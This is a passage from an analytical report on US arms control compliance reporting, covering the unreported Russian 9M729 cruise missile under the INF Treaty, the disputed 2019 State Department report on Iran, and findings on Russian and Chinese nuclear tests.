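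The case for expertise is good but does not require a merger. Verification staff can sit with the negotiators and comment on every draft while reporting to a different assistant secretary. The 1999 law was written to secure that kind of access. When the two groups share an assistant secretary, staff who think a clause cannot be verified, or that a partner has broken it, must first persuade a superior who may have negotiated it. If they fail, the Under Secretary and Congress may never learn of the disagreement.

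The annual report still has an outside check, because the director of national intelligence must concur. Assessments of whether the United States can verify a new treaty are more exposed to influence from its negotiators. In 1978 Paul Warnke vouched for the verifiability of a treaty he was negotiating himself, and since 2010 the State Department has again had one bureau both negotiating treaties and assessing their verifiability.

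## The Russian cruise missile that four annual reports did not mention

In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by testing a new cruise missile. By then Russia had been flying the missile for about six years, and officials had written in four successive annual compliance reports that there were no INF issues. American intelligence agencies had raised a question about a Russian missile test in 2010, when Rose Gottemoeller had just negotiated New START and was running the bureau that drafted the compliance report. Critics in Congress suspected the administration of keeping quiet to protect New START. Gottemoeller and her colleagues answered that the missile had looked like a legal one for years.

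### A missile that looked legal

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers. Missiles of the same range remained legal on ships and aircraft.

The treaty let states test those legal missiles on land. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the launcher had to be fixed in place, be used only for tests and look different from operational launchers. A 1,000-kilometre flight from such a launcher was therefore legal if Russia planned to put the missile on a ship, but not if it planned to put it on a lorry. As with the Soviet SA-5 radar in the 1970s, legality depended on intended use, which sensors could not detect.

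In a November 2018 press statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Coats described how Russia had used this exception. Russia first flew the missile, which it calls the 9M729 and NATO calls the SSC-8, well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each series of flights looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. Coats thought Russia had designed the tests to disguise the missile and had probably counted on legal missiles being developed at the same site to help hide it.

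American analysts thus had to show that the long and short flights involved the same missile. They also had to estimate its range, which the treaty defined as the distance a cruise missile can cover before its fuel runs out. A cruise missile can turn in flight or stop short, so one test rarely shows how far it could have gone. Inspections under the treaty had ended in May 2001, so American inspectors could no longer visit Russian missile sites to check.

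### From the first flight to the American withdrawal

Most of the dates below come from Ford and the Congressional Research Service. The September 2010 dates come from the testimony of Brian McKeon, who had handled New START for Vice President Joe Biden, and the 2011 date comes from Gottemoeller.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s, probably | Russia begins developing the missile in secret |
| 2008 | Flight tests begin at Kapustin Yar, in western Russia |
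| July 2010 | Compliance report: no INF issues |
| Mid-September 2010 | Intelligence agencies flag a possible INF problem, and two Senate committees hear of it |
| Late September 2010 | The intelligence chief mentions it at a briefing for all senators |
| December 2010 | The Senate approves New START |
| 2011 | Evidence emerges that the missile is ground-launched |
| August 2011 | Compliance report: no INF issues |
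| Late 2011 | Officials brief members of Congress on their concerns |
| August 2012 | Compliance report: no INF issues |
| November 2012 | Officials discuss a violation with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a closed session |
| May 2013 | The United States first complains to Moscow |
| July 2013 | Compliance report: no INF issues |
| November 2013 | The press reports the closed session |
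| January 2014 | The United States briefs its NATO allies, and the *New York Times* describes the tests |
| July 2014 | Compliance report: Russia is in violation |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| November 2017 | The United States publicly names the missile |
| February 2019 | The United States suspends the treaty and gives six months' notice |
| 2 August 2019 | The American withdrawal takes effect |

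### The wording of the four reports

Ford quotes a statement that appeared in every report from 2010 to 2013, that there had been "no [INF] issues raised in the intervening period". Diplomats commonly use "raised" to mean raised with the other party, and the United States did not complain to Moscow until May 2013. If the drafters meant the word that way, the statement was true in the first three reports, and it could have been true in the July 2013 report if that one covered only the previous calendar year.

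Ronald Reagan's secret 1987 directive allowed the same kind of omission. But since 1999 the law has required officials to identify "each and every question", with no exception for questions that nobody has raised with the other government.

The July 2010 report is easy to defend because the intelligence agencies did not flag the problem until that September. The next three reports are harder to defend. Their classified annexes may have covered the missile, which would have technically met the legal requirement, but anyone who read only the public text would have concluded that the treaty was being followed.

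Uncertainty does not explain the omission either, because officials could have reported their doubts without alleging a violation, as they did about Russian biological weapons in 2010.

The reports of 2011 to 2013 required the agreement of James Clapper, who became director of national intelligence in August 2010. If the department followed the law, he agreed to three reports that did not mention the missile, even though he had brought it up with senators in September 2010. Perhaps he read "raised" literally, or was satisfied with what the annexes contained. In any case, his power to withhold agreement did not get the question into the public text.

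### What Congress heard in secret

On 25 February 2014, McKeon, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee the fullest public account of who knew what and when. According to ExchangeMonitor's *DOD Nom* (2014), he said the intelligence agencies had flagged an "issue" in mid-September 2010. The Armed Services and Foreign Relations Committees heard of it one day before the Foreign Relations Committee voted on New START, and Clapper raised it with all senators later that month.

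The Congressional Research Service puts the first mention to Congress a year later, in late 2011. Both dates could be right if senators heard in 2010 about a test that nobody could yet explain, and in 2011 about a suspected violation. McKeon said almost nothing publicly about the content of the 2010 warning, so outsiders cannot tell how serious it sounded.

Two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, had written to McKeon before the hearing to ask what he knew in 2010 and whether he thought the Senate should have known too. Wicker said at the hearing that the information would have been "very helpful" during the New START debate (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2014). McKeon's written reply, which was secret, had arrived late the night before the hearing. Wicker was evidently dissatisfied with it, because he told the committee he did not believe the Senate had received everything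 it needed for "a fully informed vote". In March, *Sens. Seek to Delay SASC Vote on DOD Nom* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014) reported that two Republicans on the committee called McKeon's answers "misleading".

The Foreign Relations Committee had only one day to weigh the warning, but the full Senate had about three months. It approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two-thirds, so a clear warning of Russian cheating could conceivably have changed the result.

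Senior officials were more explicit in a closed session in November 2012, when they told lawmakers that Russia was not abiding by the treaty, according to Defense One (2013), citing the Daily Beast. John Kerry, who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and became secretary of state a few months later, was furious. The Daily Beast's *Russia’s Nuke Cheating Could Blow Up a Top Pentagon Pick* (2014), citing two officials who had read the secret transcript, reported that he said the Senate would not pass another treaty with senators "knowing somebody is cheating".

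Congress therefore knew about the problem, although its members learned of it in stages and disagree about how much they learned in 2010. The U.S. government did not tell the public or its NATO allies, whose territory the missile could reach, until January 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Senator Marco Rubio complained in February 2014 that hiding such information from allies undercut America's reliability.

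Gottemoeller later told a House hearing that officials had held about 60 briefings, hearings and meetings on the subject, more than on any other in her experience. The count ran to December 2015 and she did not break it down by year, so it shows little about the period before the New START vote. Secret briefings are also of limited use, because a senator briefed on the missile in 2011 could not say publicly that the compliance report gave a false impression.

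Secrecy also led outside critics to concentrate on the wrong missile in 2013. This was the RS-26, a ballistic missile that Russia had flown about 2,000 kilometres in two tests. Several articles, including one by John Bolton and Paula DeSutter, the former head of the verification bureau, treated these shorter flights as evidence that Russia intended to get round the INF Treaty. But Russia had also flown the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres, which made it an intercontinental missile under the treaty's rules, and American officials later confirmed that it was not the missile they were concerned about.

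### Protecting treaties, or waiting for evidence

The accusation that officials played down the violation rests partly on motive. RIA Novosti's *US Knew Russia Violated Nuclear Treaty* (2013) summarised the first press report, in which American officials worried that the violation could imperil future arms reductions if it became widely known. Thomas Karako made the critics' case in *Putin's Treaty Problem*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. He wrote that officials had concluded by 2011 that Russia had probably violated the treaty, yet "curiously" left any concern out of the annual reports. He added that the Senate had apparently not heard of the concerns before it approved New START, but McKeon's testimony contradicts him on this.

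Gottemoeller gave the other explanation most fully at a December 2015 hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *One Year Later* (2016). She said American sensors had detected Russia starting to test a cruise missile in 2008, but it could have been a lawful sea-launched or air-launched one. Analysts learned only later in the test series that it was ground-launched, and she said that information "emerged in 2011".

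Mike Rogers, who chaired the hearing, confronted Gottemoeller with a recent Denver Post interview that quoted her as saying Russia "tested starting in 2008 a ground-launched cruise missile" of a banned range. She answered that the newspaper had got it wrong. The quotation is awkward but hardly damning. The dispute was over what officials could have known in 2008, and by 2015 anyone could look back and describe that year's flights as tests of a ground-launched missile.

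Coats gives her good support on that point. His description of the two kinds of tests explains why the early flights looked innocent, and he served an administration that was about to leave the treaty and had no reason to make excuses for its predecessor. The Congressional Research Service also thought it unlikely that analysts could have reached a confident judgement from only a few launches.

The charge that officials hid a known violation to get New START approved is therefore weak. The best public evidence shows only that they had a question in 2010, which they mentioned to senators. The secret reply that Wicker read might show that they knew more.

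The need for better evidence is a much weaker excuse for the years after 2011. If Karako is right, officials already thought a violation was probable that year, and senators reportedly heard about one in November 2012. Yet on 30 January 2014 the State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, said that officials were still considering whether the tests broke the treaty, in an "intensive interagency review". The department confirmed only that it had raised the possibility of a violation with Russia and NATO allies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises INF Concerns With Russia*. The House of Representatives declared Russia in "material breach" that May, without waiting for the review.

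Psaki's statement and the secret briefings are compatible, because intelligence agencies can be confident about a missile before policy officials reach a compliance finding. Coats drew the same distinction when he said that policy agencies ultimately make such determinations. But that interval also lets a negotiating office delay the finding. Gottemoeller was by then the acting under secretary, overseeing the bureau that drafted the report, and was also, according to Psaki, in charge of dealing with the Russians on the issue. No public evidence shows that she softened or delayed the finding, but nobody in the department's arms control offices ranked high enough to overrule her if she had tried.

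Officials had legitimate reasons for some of the delay. Waiting could give Russia a chance to explain itself, and officials had to protect their sources because the Russians kept pressing to find out how the United States had detected the tests. These reasons explain the omissions in the 2011 and 2012 reports better than the one in July 2013. Moscow had known of the American suspicion since May, so the department could have included a sentence of concern without revealing anything new to it. When the department published its finding in 2014, it gave no details of the missile or the evidence, which shows that it could report the problem without exposing its sources. In June 2013, after the private complaint but before that year's report, Barack Obama publicly proposed further nuclear cuts with Russia. Muting is the likelier explanation for the 2013 omission, though the evidence is circumstantial.

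### What publication achieved

Russian officials told Gottemoeller privately that they could not identify the missile she meant. The United States had supplied the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that built the system and the coordinates of the tests. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported that Christopher Ford, then on the National Security Council staff, publicly named the missile on 29 November 2017. Russia did not acknowledge that the 9M729 existed until he named it. It then changed its defence and claimed that the missile could not fly as far as 500 kilometres.

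So publicity produced an admission that more than four years of private complaints had not, but Russia still did not comply, and it deployed the missile in 2016. Gottemoeller had argued in 2015 that the public finding imposed "significant costs", because Russia could no longer pursue the programme freely without confirming that it had broken the treaty.

The American response to the finding was also slow and diffuse. McKeon told the 2015 hearing that the Pentagon would answer the violation as part of its wider response to Russian conduct in Europe, including the annexation of Crimea. Rogers feared that the response to the violation would "blend into" the wider one. Fred Iklé had described a similar danger in 1961, that a violator might expect to absorb the consequences of being detected.

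Russian officials have never accepted the finding, and the United States has not published the flight data behind it. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military attachés what it said was the missile's canister, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a static display could not show how far the missile flew. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on the American government's word for the range. The finding seems unlikely to be overstated, because the Obama administration, which wanted to save the treaty, reached the same conclusion as the Trump administration, which left it.

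### The duties Congress added in 2014 and 2017

Congress responded with two procedures for cases that arise between annual reports or are missing from them. PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* reprints the text of both.

Under the law of 19 December 2014, the secretary of defence must notify the president of a foreign activity if two conditions are met. The secretary must have "substantial reason to believe" that the activity may be inconsistent with an arms control treaty and would pose a significant threat to American security. The activity must also be missing from the latest compliance report, or differ significantly from its description there. Before notifying the president, the secretary of defence must consult the secretary of state and the director of national intelligence. The president must then promptly refer the case to the secretary of state for an interagency review, and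 the secretary of state must send the result to six congressional committees within 60 days of the referral.

This procedure gives the Pentagon a way to force the State Department to reach a conclusion. It applies to every arms control treaty the United States is party to, and it does not expire. But the State Department still runs the review, and the secretary of defence has no deadline for deciding whether the threat is significant and the evidence substantial.

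The same law required briefings on the INF violation every six months and prompt notice to Congress if the president determined that Russia had deployed the missile or intended to.

In a law of 12 December 2017, Congress required the director of national intelligence to notify eight committees of any Russian development, deployment or test that the director determined was inconsistent with the INF Treaty. The notice was due within 15 days of the determination. The State Department had no part in this procedure, so it could not delay a notice by prolonging its own review. But the director might hesitate to make a determination, because intelligence officials usually leave legal judgements to the policy agencies. The duty also covered only one country and one treaty, and it lapsed after less than 20 months, when the United States withdrew from the treaty.

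### Whether the new duties would have changed the sequence

Neither procedure would have made a difference before September 2010, because no official had yet concluded that anything was wrong. The September warning would probably not have triggered the 15-day notice, since an unexplained test is not a determination that Russia broke the treaty. The referral procedure might have applied if the secretary of defence had read "substantial reason" broadly. If he had notified the president at once and the president had referred the case the same day, the State Department's answer would have been due in mid-November, about five weeks before the vote on New START. Given the evidence then available, the department would probably have answered that nobody could yet tell whether Russia had broken the treaty. Senators would at least have had that answer in writing, which would have left McKeon and Wicker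 less to dispute in 2014.

The referral procedure could have mattered most in 2011, once analysts knew the missile was ground-launched. A referral by the end of that year would have obliged the State Department to report its assessment by about the end of February 2012. The department did not report until July 2014. But the secretary of defence would have had to start the process, and he could have decided in good faith that a missile still in testing was not yet a significant threat. The Joint Staff did not assess the military danger until 2014, and even then it found that deployment would pose only an indirect threat to the United States itself.

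The 15-day notice would have changed less, because officials were already briefing Congress in late 2011. A formal notice might have arrived weeks or months before those briefings and reached more committees. Its main value would have been to state clearly that the intelligence chief considered the tests a violation, making it harder for policy officials to say later that the matter was still under review.

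Neither law required officials to publish anything or to correct the annual report. They could have met both duties in secret and still printed the same sentence in 2011, 2012 and 2013. The substitute report that Congress created in 2015, due on 15 June, would have done more to inform the public. The compliance reports for those three years were all late, so Clapper would have had to write his own unclassified assessment each year.

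## The 2019 report on Iran and the charge of partisanship

Critics accused the State Department of saying too little about the Russian missile, but in April 2019 other critics accused it of overstatement. Officials had used that year's compliance report to speculate about what Iran might do and left out what American intelligence agencies thought Iran was doing.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. This agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action or nuclear deal, was a political commitment without legal force. Donald Trump took the United States out of it on 8 May 2018 and had restored all the nuclear sanctions by 5 November. In July, Yleem Poblete, the head of the verification bureau, argued that the deal "was flawed at both the technical and political levels", according to the U.S. Institute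 of Peace's *State Department Official on Iran, Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018). But the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2018) confirmed in October that Iran was still keeping its side of the deal. Officials reporting on 2018 therefore had to describe a country that was complying with a deal their president had left.

### Posted, removed and posted again

The department sent the report to Congress on the evening of Monday 15 April 2019, the last day the law allowed. That day the administration also formally designated Iran's Revolutionary Guards a terrorist organisation. On Tuesday the department posted the unclassified version on its website and then took it down. It reappeared on Wednesday without explanation.

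That Wednesday, Reuters' *Dispute flares among U.S. officials over Trump administration Iran arms control report* cited five unnamed sources who described a quarrel over the text. Intelligence agencies and some State Department officials worried that the report slanted the assessment of Iran. Three of the sources said it reflected a disagreement between Poblete, whose bureau drafted it, and her superior, Under Secretary Andrea Thompson. Two said Poblete had wanted to include news stories and opinion pieces in a document that officials normally base on legal analysis of intelligence. A former official blamed "an initially inadequate draft" and said a draft of the unclassified version had contained classified information. Several sources wondered whether the administration was exaggerating the danger from Iran, as George W. Bush's administration had done with Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

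The department replied that its judgement on Iran was based on "careful assessment of all relevant information". It said it had published the short version to meet the deadline and would issue a longer one after deciding what it could declassify. It did not comment on the dispute.

On 16 May the Democratic chairmen of the House foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees, Eliot Engel, Adam Smith and Adam Schiff, wrote to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo (Office of Rep. Adam Smith, *Smith, Schiff, and Engel Demand Briefing and Documents*, 2019). They argued that the report consisted "largely of hypotheticals or opinion" and lacked the detailed unclassified account the law required. They also complained that the administration had not delivered at least two other reports it owed Congress on Iran's nuclear programme, so members could not get the missing information from those.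 They asked Pompeo to provide, by 23 May, supporting documents and a briefing on how officials had drafted the report, including the part political appointees had played.

The department missed that date. According to Reuters' *U.S. State Department Misses Deadline To Explain Iran Arms Control Report*, an unnamed official said the chairmen were about to be invited to a briefing, and a congressional aide said no invitation had come. Poblete later resigned. Weber's *Top U.S. arms control official reportedly quits State Department* cited a Washington Post account that she had repeatedly clashed with Thompson and held views closer to those of John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser. The department gave no reason for her departure.

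The full version became public on 22 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. A passage that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted described the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 August as a future event, so officials had probably finished at least that part some weeks before the release.

### How the wording on Iran changed

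The chairmen counted 54 pages in the unclassified report for 2017, 45 for 2018 and 12 for April 2019, a drop of 73 per cent in one year. Just Security's *Cooking the WMD Books*, an article by a former official of the verification bureau, gives 49 pages for 2018 and 16 for April 2019. The April report has 12 pages of text, so the count of 16 probably includes the cover, contents and end pages.

| | 2018 | April 2019 | August 2019 |
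|---|---|---|---|
| Length of unclassified report | 45 pages | 12 pages | At least 65 pages |
| Iran's past nuclear violations | Detailed analysis | Mention of a past covert weapons programme, but no finding | Violations before 2004, "resolved" at the end of 2015 |
| The nuclear deal | Iran was keeping it | Mentioned only because its limits would start to expire in 2025 | Iran's activities described, with no judgement on whether it kept the deal |
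| Iran's secret nuclear archive | Outside the period covered | Raised "serious questions" about Iran's intentions | Raised "serious questions" about intentions and about present compliance |

The description of how the 2018 edition treated Iran comes from a Just Security article whose author strongly criticised the 2019 text. The archive held documents from Iran's old weapons programme. Israel announced in April 2018 that it had seized the archive.

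The U.S. Department of State's April 2019 report gave Iran's nuclear programme one paragraph. Officials wrote that by keeping the archive and keeping many of the programme's scientists together under their former chief, Iran had raised the question of whether it "intended to preserve the option" of resuming the work. They added that new weapons work "could potentially constitute a violation" of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and so could undeclared nuclear material if any existed. A "compliance concern" is meant to cover a violation that may already have occurred, but most of this paragraph was about violations Iran might commit later. In the same section, the department stated plainly that Syria remained in violation and that North Korea's violations were unresolved, yet Iran came first and got the longest paragraph.

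Officials also left the main intelligence judgement out of the April text. In August the U.S. Department of State reported that American intelligence agencies believed Iran was "not currently undertaking the key nuclear weapons development activities" it would need to make a bomb. It also cited their 2007 estimate, made with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. Anyone who read only the April text would have learned the reasons for suspecting Iran, but not that the agencies had looked for a current weapons programme and found none.

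The August version was more complete but also harsher in places. In April, officials had only asked whether Iran meant to keep the option of building a weapon. Now they thought the evidence suggested that it had "deliberately preserved information" to help with any future decision to build one. They also repeated a claim by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that a warehouse in Tehran had once held 15 kilograms of nuclear material. They put the intelligence judgement in the supporting analysis rather than the formal finding. In April 2022, under Joe Biden, the U.S. Department of State put almost the same judgement in the finding itself, where a hurried reader would see it.

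Neither version of the 2019 report told Congress whether Iran had kept the nuclear deal. In the August version, officials explained that they would describe Iran's conduct "as a matter of discretion" but not assess it, because the United States no longer took part in the deal. That is a fair reading of the law for most of 2018, the year under review, because the reporting duty covers agreements in which the United States participates. But the United States had participated until 8 May, and officials could have judged Iran's conduct for those four months. The U.S. State Department's *2015 Report on Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control* (2015) had similarly found Iran in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in the same finding, credited it with keeping its promises under an interim nuclear deal.

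### Slant, haste or softening

The omitted intelligence judgement is the best evidence that someone slanted the April text. Including it would have taken one sentence, and the 2007 judgement had been public for more than eleven years. The chairmen, who had access to the classified annex, also said that it contained dozens of paragraphs already marked as unclassified, many similar to passages in earlier public reports. Unclassified text may still need a check before release, but that hardly explains a four-month delay.

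Other omissions look more like haste. The April compliance report did not mention the INF Treaty, although the administration was leaving that treaty over Russia's violation and had every reason to publicize it. Also on 15 April, the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2019) certified that Iran was not complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because it had never declared chemical weapons it gave to Libya between 1978 and 1987. Officials left this formal finding out of the compliance report, though an author trying to make the strongest possible case against Iran would probably have included it. Just Security also noted that the compliance report contained grammatical errors and that the department had first posted it as an editable word-processor file.

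A mixture of the two seems most likely. The first draft failed, the department cut it down to meet the deadline, and the surviving paragraph on Iran was an argument about Iran's intentions. The charge of overstatement is therefore fair for that paragraph. The more serious charge, that officials were preparing a case for war, rests on the suspicions of unnamed people, some of them outside the department.

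The chairmen exaggerated too. They were right that the report left out Russia's INF violation, but they also wrote that it made "no substantive mention of Russia". In the report, the department accused Russia of the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, and of disregarding agreements on conventional forces in Europe.

On the day the full version appeared, Pompeo's staff faced the opposite accusation. In *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence*, a story for the Sinclair Broadcast Group, Rosen (2019) cited American officials who said an earlier draft had been tougher and had described intercepted communications that showed Iran trying to buy items associated with nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines. The published text contained only the milder statement that Iran "continues to demonstrate interest" in dual-use goods that could help it make advanced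 centrifuges.

Both accusations depend on anonymous officials, but readers could check much of the Reuters account against the published report by counting its pages and seeing that the intelligence judgement was missing. Nobody outside the government can check Rosen's account, because the earlier draft is secret. Even if he was right about the draft, officials may have made the cut because governments rarely publish what they learn from intercepts. The cut would count as playing down a violation if officials had also removed the material from the classified version for political reasons, but it is unclear whether they did. The administration also had little diplomatic reason to protect Iran, since it was applying what it called "maximum pressure" to the country.

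The two stories may describe the same dispute from opposite sides. According to Reuters, Poblete wanted to use material that others thought unfit for the report, while Rosen's sources seem to have wanted a tougher text than the one they got. Rosen also reported that, because of the controversy, the department had moved the drafting from Poblete's bureau to the one responsible for nonproliferation. If so, it took the job away from the office that Congress had put in charge of it in 1999. Congress had wanted a separate verification office because negotiators might play down violations, but here the verification office was accused of overstatement, and the department apparently responded by giving the work to a bureau that dealt with nonproliferation diplomacy. The change did not last, as Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, credited the next year's report to the verification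 bureau.

### Complaints from both parties' critics

Conservatives had accused Barack Obama's administration of bias in the other direction. In *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Spring and Dodge (2012) called the 2012 compliance report "an exercise in ambiguity" that reflected the administration's policy preferences. They considered the 2005 edition, about three times as long, the proper standard. They objected that officials called it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations on biological weapons, and that officials had not raised the matter with Moscow. They also cited a letter in which a senior Pentagon official promised a congressman that the report would include more about Iran's access to Russian missile expertise, but they found nothing about it in the report.

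The critics were right to ask why the report omitted the INF Treaty, since officials had already been briefing Congress in secret about a suspected violation. But they named the wrong missile, the R-500, which American officials later distinguished from the banned 9M729. Their general charge of ambiguity is weaker. They themselves suggested that officials might have reached few firm conclusions because the United States had too few satellites and sensors, and an official who lacks evidence ought to write "unclear". They also wanted the State Department to recognise that American "nuclear weapons inferiority is destabilizing", an opinion about strategy that no compliance report could establish.

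In June 2020 the Federation of American Scientists made nearly the opposite complaint, that Trump's officials accused other countries of violations on little public evidence in order to justify leaving treaties. On nuclear testing, for example, the officials kept the details in a classified annex. They spent seven pages on Iran's nuclear activities without mentioning the nuclear deal, at a time when Pompeo was arguing that the United States still belonged to it and could therefore demand new sanctions. They spent three and a half pages on Russia's failure to keep all its 1991 and 1992 promises on shorter-range nuclear weapons, but did not mention that the United States planned a new nuclear cruise missile for its ships, which the Federation thought would break the American promises made in the same exchange.

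The pages on those old promises show how hard it is to identify bias, because the finding could be correct and overdue and still have appeared when it did for political reasons. The law covers political commitments as well as treaties, although the Federation thought it odd to include promises that were only unilateral declarations. Officials had left a known problem out of the public reports for years, and they added it when their superiors wanted arguments against arms control with Russia.

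Partisans have also objected selectively to late reports. Just Security pointed out that Republicans in Congress said little when the Bush administration produced only two reports, in 2001 and 2005, but later criticized Obama's officials for missing the annual deadline.

### Four ways to slant a report

Officials can slant a compliance report without writing anything false. They can choose which issues and facts to include, strengthen or soften the wording, move material into the classified annex, or change the publication date.

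| Device | Example under Obama | Example under Trump | What an outside reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of issues | No mention of a suspected INF violation in 2012 | No intelligence judgement on Iran in April 2019 | Earlier editions, and what international inspectors report |
| Strength of wording | "Unclear" whether Russia had met its biological weapons obligations | "Serious questions" about what Iran intended | The evidence given, and the wording used for other countries |
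| Classification | Doubts about the Russian missile, if recorded at all, only in secret annexes | Unclassified paragraphs placed in the 2019 annex | Almost nothing |
| Timing | Every edition from 2010 to 2015 two to four months late | Full 2019 text released after the INF withdrawal took effect | Publication dates |

Each of these devices can lead to violations being understated or overstated. A secret annex can hide a violation, as it may have done with the Russian missile, or it can hide facts that would make an accusation look doubtful. It hid such facts in April 2019, when the short public text left out the intelligence agencies' view of Iran.

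Critics focus most on strength of wording, but it is probably the least dangerous of the four, because readers can see the words and argue about them. Readers can't dispute a paragraph they don't know exists, and in 2019 it took committee chairmen with security clearances to discover that the annex contained unclassified passages.

### Telling bias from new evidence

The 2019 report's tougher language on Iran may reflect new evidence. Iran's nuclear archive came to light in 2018, and it bore on whether Iran had told international inspectors the truth about its past nuclear work. Any honest report on that year would have raised the subject, so the change in wording is not by itself a sign of bias.

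The archive explains what officials added to the report better than what they removed. It concerned work that American intelligence already believed had ended in 2003, and it did not change the agencies' view that Iran was not building a weapon. It also had no bearing on whether Iran was keeping within the deal's limits on enrichment, which inspectors continued to monitor. Yet officials dropped the statement that Iran was keeping the deal. That statement was still true, so policy is a more likely explanation for its removal than new evidence.

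The official wording on Iran changed, but the intelligence judgement did not. The department confirmed this in August 2019, when it wrote that the agencies "continued to assess" that Iran was not working on a weapon. In the case of the Russian missile, officials hardened their wording after analysts had learned that it was ground-launched.

Another test of partisanship is whether officials describe similar conduct by friends and enemies in similar terms. Just Security argued that if the capacity to build a weapon in future raises "serious concerns" about compliance, some allies with the technical means to build a bomb quickly would also warrant a paragraph in the report.

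The most reliable test for bias, though a slow one, is whether a later administration with different aims keeps a finding. If it does, bias is a poor explanation for the finding. Trump's officials kept Obama's finding on the Russian missile, and the judgement that Iran was not then building a weapon appeared under both Trump and Biden. The stronger claims about the archive did not last as well. By April 2020, still under Trump, the U.S. State Department had retreated from "deliberately preserved" to saying that Iran "may have" kept the material "at least in part" to preserve expertise. This change is small and may only mean that a more careful person drafted the sentence.

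### Whether intelligence concurrence worked

Dan Coats, as director of national intelligence, had to concur before the department could publish the report. In their press release, the chairmen accepted that the department had obtained intelligence "concurrence", although they attributed the power to concur to the director of the CIA. But Reuters found that intelligence officials were upset about the text. If Coats did concur, he let the department publish an account of Iran's nuclear programme that left out his own agencies' main conclusion.

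He may have approved the full classified report and left the State Department to choose what went into the short public version. He may also have found nothing to correct, because nearly every sentence about Iran's nuclear work was a conditional or an inference, and none misstated the intelligence. Concurrence protects well against false statements about what the agencies believe, but much less against omissions. James Clapper's concurrence had likewise failed to prevent an omission in the reports of 2011 to 2013, which left out the Russian missile. That omission favoured Russia, while the one in 2019 counted against Iran.

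The annex was more useful to Congress than the director's veto. The committees received the classified text along with the public one, so the chairmen could compare the two and show that officials had withheld passages that were not secret. But they could only write a letter about it, and because all three belonged to the party opposed to the president, his supporters could easily dismiss their complaint as partisan.

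Congress could reduce the problem by requiring officials to state the intelligence agencies' main conclusion in the public finding on each country, wherever secrecy allows. The present law lets them summarize those conclusions only in the annex. Officials included the agencies' main conclusion in the public finding on Iran in 2022, though no law required it. If they had done so in April 2019, readers could have compared the department's speculation about Iran's intentions with the agencies' judgement of what Iran was doing.

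## Findings on Russian and Chinese nuclear tests, 2010 to 2026

In the full 2019 report, published that August after the quarrel over Iran, officials also made a new accusation that Russia had secretly carried out nuclear tests, though apparently very small ones. They raised doubts about China too, and repeated them in later reports without naming a particular Chinese test. In February 2026, two State Department officials announced that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020.

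The announcement could mean either that the government kept a serious finding from the public for more than five years or that it promoted a doubtful one because Donald Trump wanted grounds to resume American testing.

### What counts as a test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) forbids every nuclear explosion but does not define one. The United States reads it as a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any experiment that sets off a supercritical chain reaction, in which splitting atoms cause a growing number of others to split. Laboratories may still carry out subcritical experiments, which blow up small amounts of plutonium with chemical explosives without starting such a reaction. The standard is strict because it forbids even supercritical experiments that release less nuclear energy than the chemical explosives driving them.

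Governments may not all agree on which nuclear tests the treaty bans. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the treaty's negotiators all understood it to ban supercritical reactions of any size. But Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, argue that the parties never agreed on a definition, and that it is hard to establish the exact point at which a reaction becomes self-sustaining.

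The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. All three have declared moratoriums on testing, which the compliance reports treat as a matter of adherence. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the subject of the 1980s dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, also legally requires Russia to notify the United States of planned tests. China is not a party to that treaty, and the reporting law's "each and every question" clause probably does not cover doubts about China's moratorium.

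### Why small explosions are hard to detect

Monitors detect nuclear tests mainly by their seismic waves. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The zero-yield standard forbids nuclear explosions of any size, including many that the network cannot reliably identify.

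Analysts can detect weaker signals at known test sites by using waveform cross-correlation, which Kitov (2026) describes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. A computer searches new data for the shape of a signal recorded from an earlier event nearby. This can reveal signals about ten times weaker than an ordinary detector can find by looking for a sudden rise in energy above the background noise. Liang cites two specialists at an American weapons laboratory who think that recordings of past tests might reveal new tests as small as a few tons at the same site. However, establishing what caused a weak signal is harder than detecting it.

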